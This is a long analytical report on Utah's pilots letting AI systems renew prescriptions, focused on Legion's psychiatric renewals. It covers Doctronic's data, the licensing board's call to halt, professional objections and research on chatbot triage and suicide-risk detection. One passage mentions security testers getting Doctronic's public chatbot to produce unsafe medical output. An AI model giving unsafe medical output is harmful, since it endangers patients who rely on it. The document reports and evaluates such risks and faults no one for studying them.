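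News reports on the data sheet give only percentages, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. If it covered 200 requests, the AI would have recommended 144 renewals, and both physicians would have queried about four of them. With so few cases, the long-run share of AI-recommended renewals that both physicians would query could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 7%.

The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since started an independent review, but no findings from it appear to be public as of early December.

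The published figures also omit most of what Utah planned to measure. The Utah Department of Commerce promised in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* to track whether patients got their medicine on time and kept taking it, how satisfied they were, and how the service affected costs and workloads. So far the state has relayed anecdotes, such as praise for the service's multilingual support and round-the-clock hours. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts" but gave no number.

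About seven months after the January announcement, Doctronic was still in its first phase, with a physician checking every renewal. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, an Associated Press story published in The Philadelphia Inquirer over the summer, reported that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. No later report describes that move, so all the published results come from an AI and a physician working together.

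### Do physicians agree with the AI as often as with each other?

The State of Utah claimed in slides for its Medical Licensing Board that Doctronic's early data showed reviewers agreeing with the AI as often as they agree with each other. The slides are undated, but they list changes to the pilot that match proposals the Office of AI Policy made on 6 May, so they probably came later. They do not mention the new pilots of early October, which suggests that officials presented them in late spring or summer.

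The slides include no numbers to support the claim, but the second review of queried renewals allows a rough estimate. The first physician queried 9% of the renewals that the AI recommended, and both physicians queried 3%, so the second overruled the first on about 6%. If the second physician was about as strict as the first, they would also have queried about 6% that the first had accepted. Two physicians reviewing all of these renewals would then disagree on about 12% and agree on 88%, slightly below the 91% agreement between physicians and the AI.

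The claim is plausible on that estimate, but weaker than it sounds. The second physician may have known that a colleague had already questioned the case, which would affect their answer. More importantly, the AI recommended renewal in all of these cases, so the 91% is the share of its recommendations that physicians accepted, and software that approved everyone would have agreed with the physicians just as often.

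A fair comparison would need two physicians to decide the same requests without seeing the AI's answer, and the state has not published one.

### The Medical Licensing Board asks for a halt

The Medical Licensing Board first heard about Doctronic's pilot after it had started. Zach Boyd, who directs the Office of AI Policy, came to the board's March meeting to discuss it. According to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026), several members complained that the company was renewing prescriptions without seeing patients, which they considered practicing medicine without a license. Boyd told them that individual physicians could not opt out, because the choice belonged to the patient. The board's chair, family physician Alan Smith, said he feared nothing would happen "until we have some deaths".

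On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter that recommended suspending the pilot immediately. They argued that each renewal requires a new clinical judgment, in which the prescriber looks for side effects and new drug interactions, adjusts the dose if necessary and checks that the drug still works. Without this, they said, patients could stay on poor treatment for months or years. They also objected that the state had not consulted them, and accused it of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override patient safety.

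The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the Office of AI Policy argued in a joint reply that the pilot was already operating safely because a licensed physician was approving every renewal. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the state had no financial interest in the result. In a footnote, they also suggested that the board had sidestepped Utah's open-meetings law by writing its letter outside a public meeting.

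KUER noted that the reply did not give those medical reviewers' overall conclusions. The department told KUER that the board's concerns seemed "rooted in misperceptions" and that state law did not require it to consult the board.

The state had the better argument about immediate risk, since the AI could not yet send out a renewal on its own. But the board mainly objected to renewals without a proper assessment, and that objection becomes more serious in the later phases. The agencies answered that in every phase the AI must assess side effects, drug interactions and whether the drug still works, and must pass complex cases to a physician. Patients must also see a physician at regular intervals. Doctronic would have to show "consistent safety" before moving to the next phase, but the agencies gave no figure for it. Even in the first phase, the physician judged each case from information the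 AI had gathered, which is less than the reassessment the board wanted.

Doctronic replied that it was following the process as designed. Its founders argued in a blog post that the greater danger is patients going without medicine because they can't get a renewal in time (quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*).

Daniel Aaron, a University of Utah law professor with a medical degree who co-wrote a journal article on the pilot, sided with the board. He told KUER that the state should suspend and redesign the program. From what he knew of Doctronic's data collection, he worried that the pilot could harm patients and produce data too poor to learn from.

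In May, the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) also backed the call for a suspension. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, wrote to the board on 25 June, arguing that agreement rates alone cannot show that the AI is safe to use independently. It said that reviewers had queried some AI-approved renewals, and that this was a reason to keep physicians involved. It asked for independent studies of whether the system misses important problems and urged the board to oppose renewals without a physician's review until such evidence exists.

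### What the state changed

The state let the pilot continue but restricted it further. In its memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats that can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms in some patients. The slides to the board report that the state removed one drug from the list, most likely flecainide. The Associated Press reported that the state had removed "several" drugs, including one for irregular heartbeats. Both accounts could be right at different times, because the office had suggested excluding flecainide's entire class of drugs.

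The memo also proposed extra checks for riskier drugs that stayed on the list, none of them antidepressants. Before renewing a blood thinner such as apixaban, the AI would have to ask about unusual bleeding, signs of a brain hemorrhage, recent use of painkillers such as ibuprofen, and recent or planned procedures. Any yes would send the case to a physician. Patients would also have to see a physician after about 90 days and have current lab results on file. For long-term prednisone, a steroid, the first visit would come at 60 days.

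Medical and pharmacy experts reviewed Doctronic's list before launch and removed several drugs, but flecainide stayed on it until members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns. Experts can miss a dangerous drug, or a dangerous use of an ordinary one, in a single review. Legion's formulary is much shorter, but the safety of some of its drugs also depends on details the AI has to ask about, such as the patient's age for citalopram.

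The office decided not to require a medical chart or a video visit for renewals because it feared such a requirement could exclude people without a regular doctor. They make up about 22% of Utah adults, according to one estimate it cited.

Relations with the board seem to have improved. Boyd told Fierce Healthcare that his office had set up a joint working group with the board. The state's new advisory group on health care AI includes Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor who had published criticism of the pilot. According to TechTarget, she found the contract unclear on Doctronic's accountability for injuries and warned that a company can make major changes to an approved AI with less scrutiny than it faced at the start.

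Outside security testers also got Doctronic's public chatbot to give unsafe medical output. The Office of AI Policy responded that the pilot's guardrails make harm to typical users much less likely and that hard stops prevent the AI from dispensing controlled substances. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) noted that the renewal system has some safeguards separate from the public chatbot.

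### Utah's later pilots

By early October, Utah had approved three more health AI pilots. Nolla Health's is the first to let an AI write an initial prescription. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported that the service starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of physician review. The pilot runs for a year and covers only mild to moderate acne, according to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026).

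August AI will handle renewals, as Doctronic and Legion do. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reported that Expect Fitness's AI, in the remaining pilot, will produce care plans for pelvic floor therapy. Vaidya said the new pilots could eventually deliver care plans and medicines without human review.

Intermountain Health also has its own agreement with the state, and Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that University of Utah Health had signed on too. These established health systems keep detailed charts on their patients, so they could compare what a patient tells an AI with what the patient's doctors have recorded. Legion and Doctronic would find that much harder with patients from other clinics.

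The program may soon grow much larger. In its slides, the state asked the Medical Licensing Board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals, which would give the board the early input it didn't have on Doctronic. But Utah approved the October pilots without publishing any findings from the independent review of its first pilot. The expansion suggests that the state is confident in the program, but it isn't evidence that AI renewals are safe.

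### How much applies to psychiatric renewals

Doctronic's five-month results may include some requests for antidepressants, but the published figures don't separate them from requests for other drugs. If a tenth of 200 requests were for antidepressants, those 20 cases would be far too few to estimate how often the AI misses mania or suicidal thoughts.

Doctronic's overall agreement rate is a poor guide to Legion's, because Doctronic's physicians sometimes held back a renewal to see lab results. Legion's AI cannot renew drugs that need new lab work, so its reviewers should have fewer reasons to disagree. That could raise the agreement rate without making the psychiatric judgments any better. A physician can see that a kidney test is missing from the file, but if a patient leaves out a week of little sleep and reckless spending, the reviewer can't tell from the file and will probably approve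 the renewal.

After physicians called some of Doctronic's escalations overly cautious, Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. The state wrote in its data sheet that it was in no hurry for this change. Legion may feel more pressure to loosen its system, because an unnecessary escalation could count against its 98% pass mark.

Loosening the AI's screening is risky in psychiatry because the same answer can have very different causes. A patient who reports sleeping badly may have a noisy neighbor, returning depression or the beginnings of mania. If Legion changed its AI to let more harmless cases through, it would probably let some dangerous ones through too.

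The escalation rate also gives an early indication of how much of clinicians' time an AI might save. If Legion's AI escalated 28% of requests, as Doctronic's did, a patient renewing every three months would need a clinician's attention about once a year, in addition to the two regular appointments that Legion's patients must have.

Doctronic's AI may start with better information than Legion's. It checks pharmacy records, which could reveal that a patient on sertraline also takes lithium, or hasn't picked up the sertraline for four months. The published accounts of Legion's pilot mention a photo of the pill bottle as proof of the prescription, but not a pharmacy record check. Without one, Legion's AI and its reviewers could both miss warning signs that Doctronic's system would catch.

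## What psychiatrists, pharmacists and the company argue

The psychiatrists who have commented publicly on Legion's pilot doubt that it solves an important problem. Legion and the state say it will get stable patients their medicine sooner and save clinicians time. Most of the wider professional reaction is about Doctronic and applies to Legion only where the two services work alike. None of these commentators has reported testing Legion's AI, so they are more reliable about how psychiatric care works than about how well this software will perform.

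### Who would gain access

Brent Kious told Hart that the service "will not increase access for those who are most in need of care", because patients need a treatment plan before they can use it. He also said most psychiatrists are probably happy to renew a prescription for free, without an appointment, unless they are worried about the patient or the drug carries a real risk. Legion's AI must turn away or escalate those same cases. If Kious is right, Legion would charge $19 a month for renewals that most psychiatrists would probably do for free.

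The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy calls renewals "high-volume and high-friction" and argues that faster renewals prevent "avoidable mental health deterioration". Legion's president, Arthur MacWaters, told Hart that the pilot was critical to expanding access for "hundreds of thousands of people" in Utah's shortage areas. That figure includes everyone living in those areas. If one in ten of the state's 500,000 underserved residents took a drug on the pilot's list and met its rules, 50,000 people could use the service, and some would already have a prescriber who renews promptly.

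Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor, has made a better case for the state's side, though she was writing about Doctronic. *JAMA Health Forum* published her commentary, *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, on 19 March, the day Utah and Legion signed their agreement. She argued that many patients struggle to get or afford a visit, and that rural clinician shortages and cuts to Medicaid and insurance subsidies will make this worse. Patients who email a request instead add unpaid work to the prescriber's already heavy administrative load. Kious and Mello could both be right, since a psychiatrist may gladly renew one patient's sertraline but resent having 40 requests to handle at the end of the day.

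Whether Legion's AI would shorten that queue depends partly on the pilot's safeguards. If a clinician spends five minutes on each renewal request, the AI saves at most 20 minutes a year for a patient who renews every three months. But the pilot also requires a visit about every six months, so a patient who would otherwise see a psychiatrist once a year needs an extra follow-up, which lasts half an hour at Legion's clinic.

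A clinician who sees the patient every six months can write enough refills to last until the next visit, which would leave the AI nothing to renew. The service would be most useful when this routine is interrupted, for example when a psychiatrist retires, an appointment is cancelled or a patient loses insurance. Kious may be right about the typical established patient but underestimate how many people are in these situations. Legion could find out by asking new users whether they have a current prescriber and how long they would have to wait for a renewal.

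### Staying on a drug too long

Kious also fears that automated renewals could add to an "epidemic of over-treatment" in psychiatry, with some patients taking drugs for longer than they need. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, told Hart that some people do well on long-term medication, while others may benefit from reducing or stopping it. Telling them apart, he said, takes "more active management".

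The AI can most easily approve renewals for patients who feel well, have no side effects and have taken the same dose for years. A psychiatrist might suggest that such a patient try coming off the drug. A chatbot that asks only whether the medicine is working would treat the patient's "yes" as a reason to continue, even if the depression would no longer return without treatment.

The required visits are the best answer to this objection, because a clinician can bring up a lower dose. Alan Smith, the chair of Utah's Medical Licensing Board, gave some support for the six-month interval when he discussed Doctronic. He said he often finds that a patient's history or situation has changed after six months, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. But under the published rules, a brief video call with a clinician the patient has never met would be enough, and that clinician wouldn't have to discuss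 stopping the medication.

Kious's two objections are also in tension. If many psychiatrists renew prescriptions without an appointment, patients in ordinary care can also stay on a drug for years without much review. A fixed visit every six months might give some of them more attention than they get now. To show that Legion makes over-treatment worse, researchers would need to compare its patients with similar patients whose own psychiatrists renew their prescriptions. Trials can show how many long-term users could stop safely, but not how often a clinician would have suggested stopping.

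Mello wrote in *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that doctors use the end of a prescription to bring patients in and check on other health problems, an opportunity that is lost if the renewal replaces the visit. The American College of Physicians likewise argued that a refill request can be a chance to spot a worsening condition or a complication of the drug. But if a visit is required, a patient who can't get one may run out of medicine. Legion's rule allows renewals between visits, which seems a reasonable compromise if patients attend those visits.

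The chatbot could ask once a year whether the patient has thought about taking less of the drug, and pass the answer to the clinician who does the next check-in. This would be inexpensive, and the AI would not have to give advice.

### What a chatbot cannot see

A patient in a hurry may tell a chatbot whatever will get the drug approved. Kious told Hart that software may also make it easier to keep changing the answers until the request goes through. He acknowledged that patients mislead human clinicians too, and that much of psychiatry relies on what patients report. But when he sees patients, he also notices what they leave out and how they present themselves. A person who is becoming manic may talk fast and jump between subjects, and someone who is severely depressed may speak slowly and look neglected, but neither would be apparent from a typed answer of "fine."

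MacWaters replied that "risks exist in any remote care model, whether AI-assisted or fully human-led". He has a point, since a psychiatrist who renews a prescription without an appointment doesn't see the patient's face either. But that psychiatrist has usually met the patient before and knows what they are like when well. MacWaters's comparison works better for telehealth companies that renew prescriptions for patients they have never met.

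He also said that Legion's process "does not rely on a single self-reported answer to unlock treatment", and pointed to the limits on drugs and patients, the AI's safety screens, the pharmacist's involvement and the option of a human clinician. The drug list protects patients however they answer, and the pharmacist may catch a dangerous combination, but the rest of the screening still depends largely on what the patient reports. Several questions are better than one, but a person determined to get the drug can slant every answer, and someone who doesn't realize that they are manic may get several wrong.

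People have less reason to lie to get the drugs on Legion's list than to get stimulants or sedatives. They are more likely to hide something to avoid a delay. Someone with three capsules of venlafaxine left may deny having suicidal thoughts because admitting them would send the request to a human. Legion could reduce that pressure by telling patients at the start how they can get a short supply while a clinician reviews their case. It could also keep each patient's first answers and escalate the case if the patient starts again and changes them. Neither step appears in the published accounts.

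The American Psychiatric Association argues in its *AI Prescribing Blog* (2026) that psychiatry has some difficulties of its own, such as treating patients who use other substances or take several medicines, and telling bipolar disorder apart from borderline personality disorder or post-traumatic stress disorder. It says such cases take nuanced judgment, observation over time and a strong relationship with the patient. Legion's AI is not allowed to diagnose anyone, and its drug list excludes many complex patients, but it still has to recognize when a simple case has become complex.

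Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who works with technology companies on mental health, says nearly all large language models can struggle to recognize manic or psychotic content, especially when it appears gradually (Eck, 2026, *Millions Already Turn to AI for Therapy. Is It Safe?*). She was discussing these models in general, so Legion would need to measure how well its own system recognizes such content before it enrolls anyone.

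Mohamed Jalloh, a pharmacist on the editorial board of Drug Topics, thinks it would not be prudent for AI to renew prescriptions, especially in mental health. He said psychiatric drugs may need adjusting after "sudden extraordinary events" and that a bot is unlikely to accommodate that. Legion's AI must escalate worsening symptoms, so it should flag many patients after a bereavement or divorce. It could still miss someone who lost a spouse last week and says the medicine is working as usual. Asking about major recent events would partly address Jalloh's objection, but the AI would also have to judge which events matter.

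### The prescriber who may never hear about it

In ordinary care, a prescriber can learn something about a patient from a renewal request. A request that arrives six weeks late may mean that the patient has been skipping doses. If the request goes to an AI service instead, the prescriber may not see it.

David Nau, the Ohio Northern University pharmacy professor, raised this concern about Doctronic. He told Drug Topics that a patient's usual prescriber would not know about an AI renewal without looking for it. In psychiatry, the prescriber might wrongly assume that a patient had stopped a drug, or start a second antidepressant without knowing about the first. The patient could also get the same drug from both the psychiatrist and the AI, which would be dangerous for someone at risk of an overdose.

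The state seems to accept the concern, since its slides list better requirements for health records and continuity of care among the changes to Doctronic's pilot. Its summaries of Legion's agreement mention no similar change. An automatic message to the prescriber after each renewal would solve most of the problem for patients who agree to share the information. Some may refuse because they have fallen out with their psychiatrist, and a clinician would probably want to know about that too.

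Nau was not surprised that a state would test AI prescribing, but he doubted it would save pharmacies much work. Many patients learn they are out of refills only when the pharmacy tells them, and the pharmacy may then contact their usual doctor anyway. Patients who lack internet access or are uncomfortable with technology may not use the AI at all.

He also hoped that Utah would give pharmacists at least as much authority to renew prescriptions as an AI that knows less about the patient. This would give patients an alternative to Legion's service at the place where they already collect their medicine. Pharmacists would need enough time to do this, and they would still have to recognize psychiatric warning signs. Utah could test both approaches side by side.

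### Whether testing should come first

Kious told Hart, "This is something that could be safe in principle ..." He compared current systems to alchemy and wanted more transparency, science and testing before companies ask people to use them. Torous said he would personally avoid the service for now, and suggested that patients whose treatment plan works stay with their clinician.

Neither psychiatrist rejects medical AI altogether. Torous told Congress in November 2025 that millions of Americans find some support in AI and that his team's research has shown it can help. He wants researchers to test these tools with the people who use them. Eck reported that Torous also said the field has no agreed definitions for degrees of harm, which makes it hard for regulators to hold companies to account. Legion's monthly reports on "adverse outcomes" could have the same problem, because clinicians might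 disagree about whether a missed week of sertraline counts as harm or only a relapse does.

Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, has criticized how Utah regulates these services. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026), an essay on Doctronic, calls the state's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook" in its subtitle. He isn't opposed to AI prescribing, but he told the Associated Press that the state should have demanded data on renewals before the service opened. He said in the story, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that officials were mostly "accepting the company's word on good faith".

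The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy denies that companies set their own safety benchmarks. It says companies can propose benchmarks, but the office and the licensing agency must approve them, with advice from clinical reviewers, before anyone signs an agreement. The office also says outside evaluators will vet proposals from now on. Legion signed its agreement in March, so that review may have come too late to cover it.

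Both sides want evidence but disagree mainly about whether to collect it before or during the service. The state can reasonably argue that having a clinician check the first 250 requests protects patients, and that some problems will appear only with real users. But those users would also be paying customers, and Legion could have tested some things first on past cases or invented patients. The critics have the better argument on anything such a test can measure, including whether the AI spots mania or a dangerous drug combination, but only a live service can show whether people answer its questions honestly and collect their medicine on time.

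Mello's commentary falls between the two positions. She wrote that the Doctronic pilot deserved "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand" and credited its safeguards. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that she also found little evidence on how well the system performed and no plan for independent evaluation. Utah has since started an outside evaluation of Doctronic, which addresses part of her criticism.

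### Positions of the professional bodies

The American Psychiatric Association takes a more open position than several other medical groups. It says carefully designed pilots can play an important role, and that AI could expand access if clinicians' judgment remains central. Its page discussing Utah's programs was last updated on 26 March, a week after Utah and Legion signed their agreement, but does not name Legion.

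The association asks for human oversight of higher-risk decisions, independent clinical validation before widespread use, openness about training data and performance, clear liability, and continuous monitoring. Legion's plan provides for oversight and monitoring, but the company has published no independent validation or performance figures. The association also wants regular checks for bias, but the public summaries of Legion's agreement include no such requirement. A sample of 250 requests might include too few older patients or Spanish speakers to reveal bias.

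The American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' group, has been more critical. Its chief executive, John Whyte, was responding to Doctronic's launch when he told Fortune in January that medicine involves "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as answers, and that decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. His objection would apply to Legion mainly after the first 250 requests.

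Michelle McOmber, head of the Utah Medical Association, called Doctronic's program "completely inappropriate" in a MedPage Today interview reposted by Awesome Capital (2026). She worried about drug interactions, the privacy of patients' records, whose name would be on a renewal, and who would be liable for it. Utah's rules for Legion specify whose name goes on the order and keep the usual privacy laws in force. Her concern about drug interactions is harder to dismiss unless Legion checks pharmacy records.

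Consumer groups have focused on how the safeguards weaken over time. In a July letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards, Public Citizen (2026) and other groups warned that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Legion's plan fits that description. The groups' objection is strong here because 1,250 requests would provide little evidence about rare harms, although reducing checks as evidence accumulates is a normal way to introduce a new system.

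### Supporters outside the company and the state

Adam Meier, health policy director at the Cicero Institute, supports AI medical services and attributes resistance to them mainly to the economic fears of doctors and other health workers, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. The institute is a pro-AI think tank founded by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. Its template for licensing AI medical services has shaped bills in several states.

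Doctors have money at stake when a renewal requires a visit. But Kious says many psychiatrists renew for free, and Mello describes renewals by email as unpaid work, so doctors would lose little income if Legion took over those renewals. Even a critic with a financial motive can be right that a chatbot may miss mania. Meier's argument is a reason to check doctors' claims against data, and the company's claims warrant the same check because Legion has an interest in subscriptions.

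According to Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*, legal and medical scholars who examined the Doctronic pilot saw possible benefits in carefully defined settings, particularly if the service helps people with chronic illness keep taking their medicine. Legion's short list of drugs and stable patients could be such a setting, but it is not yet known whether its service improves adherence.

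Mello considers most of the drugs in Doctronic's pilot low risk but warns of "scope creep". She argues in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that approving one use of AI in health care can quickly lead to a much larger role than anyone intended. Nolla Health's acne pilot, which Utah approved six months after Legion's, already goes beyond renewals, though it covers only creams and other treatments for the skin. Utah also seems to have learned from the earlier dispute. ASCO AI in Oncology reported that Nolla worked with the state's medical board before launch and that dermatologists reviewed its plan.

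### What surveys have asked

No public survey appears to cover what Utah's patients or psychiatrists think of AI renewals of psychiatric drugs. In a November 2025 poll, 12% of US adults said they were likely to use a chatbot for mental health support within six months, according to Eck. A person might want to talk to a chatbot but not trust it with a prescription, or the reverse.

More than three-quarters of psychologists in an American Psychological Association survey had patients who discussed using AI for mental health, according to epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026). The survey measured how often the subject comes up in therapy, and most psychologists don't prescribe.

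The nearest evidence on prescribing comes from a trial in which an AI agent prescribed stem cell transplant patients a drug to prevent a serious complication. *Factors Affecting the Receptiveness of Chinese Internists and Surgeons*, the same researchers' plan for a wider survey of doctors, concludes from the trial that both doctors and patients can be receptive to autonomous prescribing. The setting was very different from Legion's, because hospital teams watch transplant patients closely, while Legion's users may be alone at home.

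Legion could ask the people on its waitlist what they would do without the service. If most would message their psychiatrist, Kious is probably right that the benefits are overstated. The state's case for access would be much stronger if many would miss doses or pay for an appointment they can't afford.

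## Experiments on AI in medication decisions and patient screening

Legion has not published a test of its renewal system, so the closest evidence comes from experiments on other AI systems that do parts of the same job. To renew an antidepressant safely, an AI has to get the relevant facts from the patient, notice warning signs in the answers, and check the drug and dose against that information. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately, often on models that newer ones have replaced.

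### Doctronic's 500 cases

*Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) compared Doctronic's AI with human clinicians on 500 consecutive urgent-care telehealth visits from the first week of March 2025. The study helped bring AI renewals to Utah. According to Managed Healthcare Executive, its results convinced Doctronic's founders that their system could renew prescriptions safely and impressed the state's Department of Commerce.

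The AI system consists of more than 100 cooperating agents, and the paper does not name the language models behind them. Each patient first described the problem to the AI in a text chat, which typically took about eight minutes. The AI wrote a note with several possible diagnoses and a treatment plan, and then a clinician saw the same patient by video and wrote a separate note. The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and the two treatment plans were compatible in 99.2%.

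The clinicians received the AI's note before they met the patient, so some may have adopted its plan. Another language model, which the paper calls GPT-4.0, judged whether the AI's and clinicians' plans were compatible, and accepted fairly loose matches. In one example, the AI ranked a viral sore throat first and strep throat third, while the clinician diagnosed strep. The AI had suggested a strep test, with amoxicillin if the result was positive, and the judging model counted the two plans as compatible.

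A physician then reviewed the cases where the top diagnoses differed and preferred the AI's note in 36% of them and the clinician's in 9%. In the rest, the diagnoses were really the same or the physician could not decide. But the physician could easily recognize which notes the AI had written, and all eight of the paper's authors own shares in Doctronic. Nobody followed the patients to see whether they got better. Hayat and colleagues acknowledge that their findings therefore show "agreement, not accuracy". Doctronic advertises the treatment-plan result on its website as "99% Accuracy".

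The sample notes in the appendix are more useful than the percentages for judging renewals. In three of the four pairs, the clinician learned something relevant that is missing from the AI's note. The AI recorded that a woman with a white coating in her throat had no recent changes in her medicines, but she had taken an antibiotic the week before. It recorded that a man with acid reflux was taking his usual medicine, but he told the clinician that he took it only when he needed it. The AI's note on the patient with the sore throat left out that the patient's daughter had just had strep.

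Four examples chosen by the authors cannot show how often this happens. But in two of them, the AI missed the kind of information a safe renewal depends on, such as what else the patient takes and whether they take the drug as prescribed.

The study is also weak evidence for psychiatric renewals because it tested a different task. The most common diagnoses were sinusitis, flu and bronchitis, and these patients came because they felt ill and wanted to know why. A patient renewing sertraline may feel fine and want only the pills, so the AI has to detect changes the patient has not complained about, such as mania. Even a perfect result on all 500 visits would not show that Doctronic's AI can do this.

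### What patients leave out

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much an AI's performance changes when ordinary people supply the facts. They gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios to act out and asked what might be wrong and how urgently the patient needed care. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home.

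When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, worse than the group using their own sources. The models alone chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases, compared with fewer than 44.2% for the people using them.

To find out why, the researchers read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and more symptoms came up later in only seven of those. Small differences in wording could also change the advice greatly. Two participants described the same kind of brain bleed in very similar messages, but one got advice to lie down in a dark room while the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

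Legion's patients should do better in some ways, because they will describe their own lives instead of acting out a scenario, and the chatbot will ask them specific questions. The three models tested are also well behind today's. The finding is most relevant to facts the chatbot doesn't ask about, which could include recent heavy drinking by a patient on bupropion.

Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient. The scores were higher than those with real people and only weakly related to them. Tests on simulated patients are therefore a poor guide to how often real patients would mention a warning sign.

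Newer models still have some trouble with patients who volunteer little. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 models in October with simulated patients who had different communication styles. The three models scored about 9 to 12 points higher with one kind of patient, who supplied more information, than with another. In some conversations, the patient asked for a focused answer and the model gave one but stopped gathering information too early. Someone who wants a renewal before the pharmacy closes might well ask for a focused answer too.

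Human doctors may still be better at this part of the job. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compared primary care physicians with AI systems that can talk to patients in 120 telehealth encounters. The physicians matched or beat one of them, AI co-clinician, in every area. Some of the largest gaps were in empathy and in taking a thorough medical history. The AI came closer on the quality of the treatment plan, with 82% to the physicians' 90%.

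### Suicide risk and mania

Leading chatbots recognize most psychiatric emergencies when a message contains all the information they need. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) gave each chatbot short messages about people with psychiatric problems and asked it to choose one of four levels of urgency. In total, 23 answers rated an emergency as less urgent than it was, an average of about 1.5 per chatbot.

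The chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 of these mistakes, as they did in about 96% of their answers overall. A company that escalated only the cases where its model reported low confidence would have missed every one. The researchers also made sure that each message included all the facts needed for the right answer, which real patients won't do reliably.

*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of earlier experiments, found that chatbots did reasonably well when suicide risk was obviously low or obviously high, but failed in between. Most of these experiments used models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so today's models may do better. But many of Legion's difficult cases are likely to be in this middle range, such as a patient who writes only that they are "tired of everything".

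OpenAI's consumer health chatbot had problems as recently as February. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it on cases that three physicians had already assessed. The chatbot rated 52% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were, Medical Economics reported, and its banner for a suicide crisis line appeared inconsistently. Legion's required escalations could fail in a similar way.

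OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product, according to Medical Brief. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) gives this some support. It tested five leading models, though not ChatGPT Health itself, on 17 scenarios. The models were right 63.6% of the time when they had to answer in the style of an exam, and 70.1% of the time with ordinary patient messages. The researchers also changed the models' background instructions, so the exam format may not explain the whole difference.

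More recent results are mixed. In *ELICITED* (August 2026), a test of how well models judge the urgency of emergency department cases, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 reported lower confidence when they badly underestimated a patient's condition, but most other models did not. Low confidence from the best new models may therefore become a useful reason to call a human, but this would need to be confirmed for psychiatric patients.

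Models available at the same time can also differ a lot. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) tested three of them on questions about breathing problems. Out of 50 high-risk answers, ChatGPT-5.5 gave four that underestimated the urgency, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave eight and Grok 4.1 gave eleven. Legion has not named the model it will use in Utah.

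An update can change a model's behavior too. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models directly answered questions about suicide. For five questions that clinicians rated as high risk, GPT-5 gave a direct answer 34% of the time, GPT-5.1 79% and GPT-5.2 56%. Stamatis works for the company behind Ash, a competing mental health chatbot that did better in the test. A direct answer doesn't prove that the model failed to see the risk, but changes this large are a good reason for Legion to repeat its safety tests whenever it changes models.

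There is far less research on mania. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies of general-purpose models, of which eleven concerned suicide risk and only four concerned bipolar disorder or other mood disorders. In some of the studies, models did worse on conditions whose diagnosis depends on when symptoms began and how they developed.

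Screening for mania is likely to be difficult for the same reason. A patient who sleeps four hours a night may always have done so or may have suddenly started, and the AI can't tell which from a single answer. It would need to ask how much the patient usually sleeps, or have a record from an earlier renewal.

### Choosing and checking a drug

Leung and colleagues found 14 studies in which models supported clinical decisions, including decisions about medication. Thirteen used written cases and the other was a training simulation. GPT-4 often chose suitable antidepressants, but in many evaluations its choices also included poor options or drugs the patient should not take. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so these results are a poor guide to what current models can do. Legion's AI also has an easier task, since it only has to check whether a drug someone else chose is still safe.

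Two experiments with pharmacists come closer to that task. For *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (2025), Ong, Jin and colleagues wrote 40 hospital cases containing 91 prescribing errors and other drug problems. Six pharmacists found 46% of the problems on their own and 61% with help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the difference was not statistically significant.

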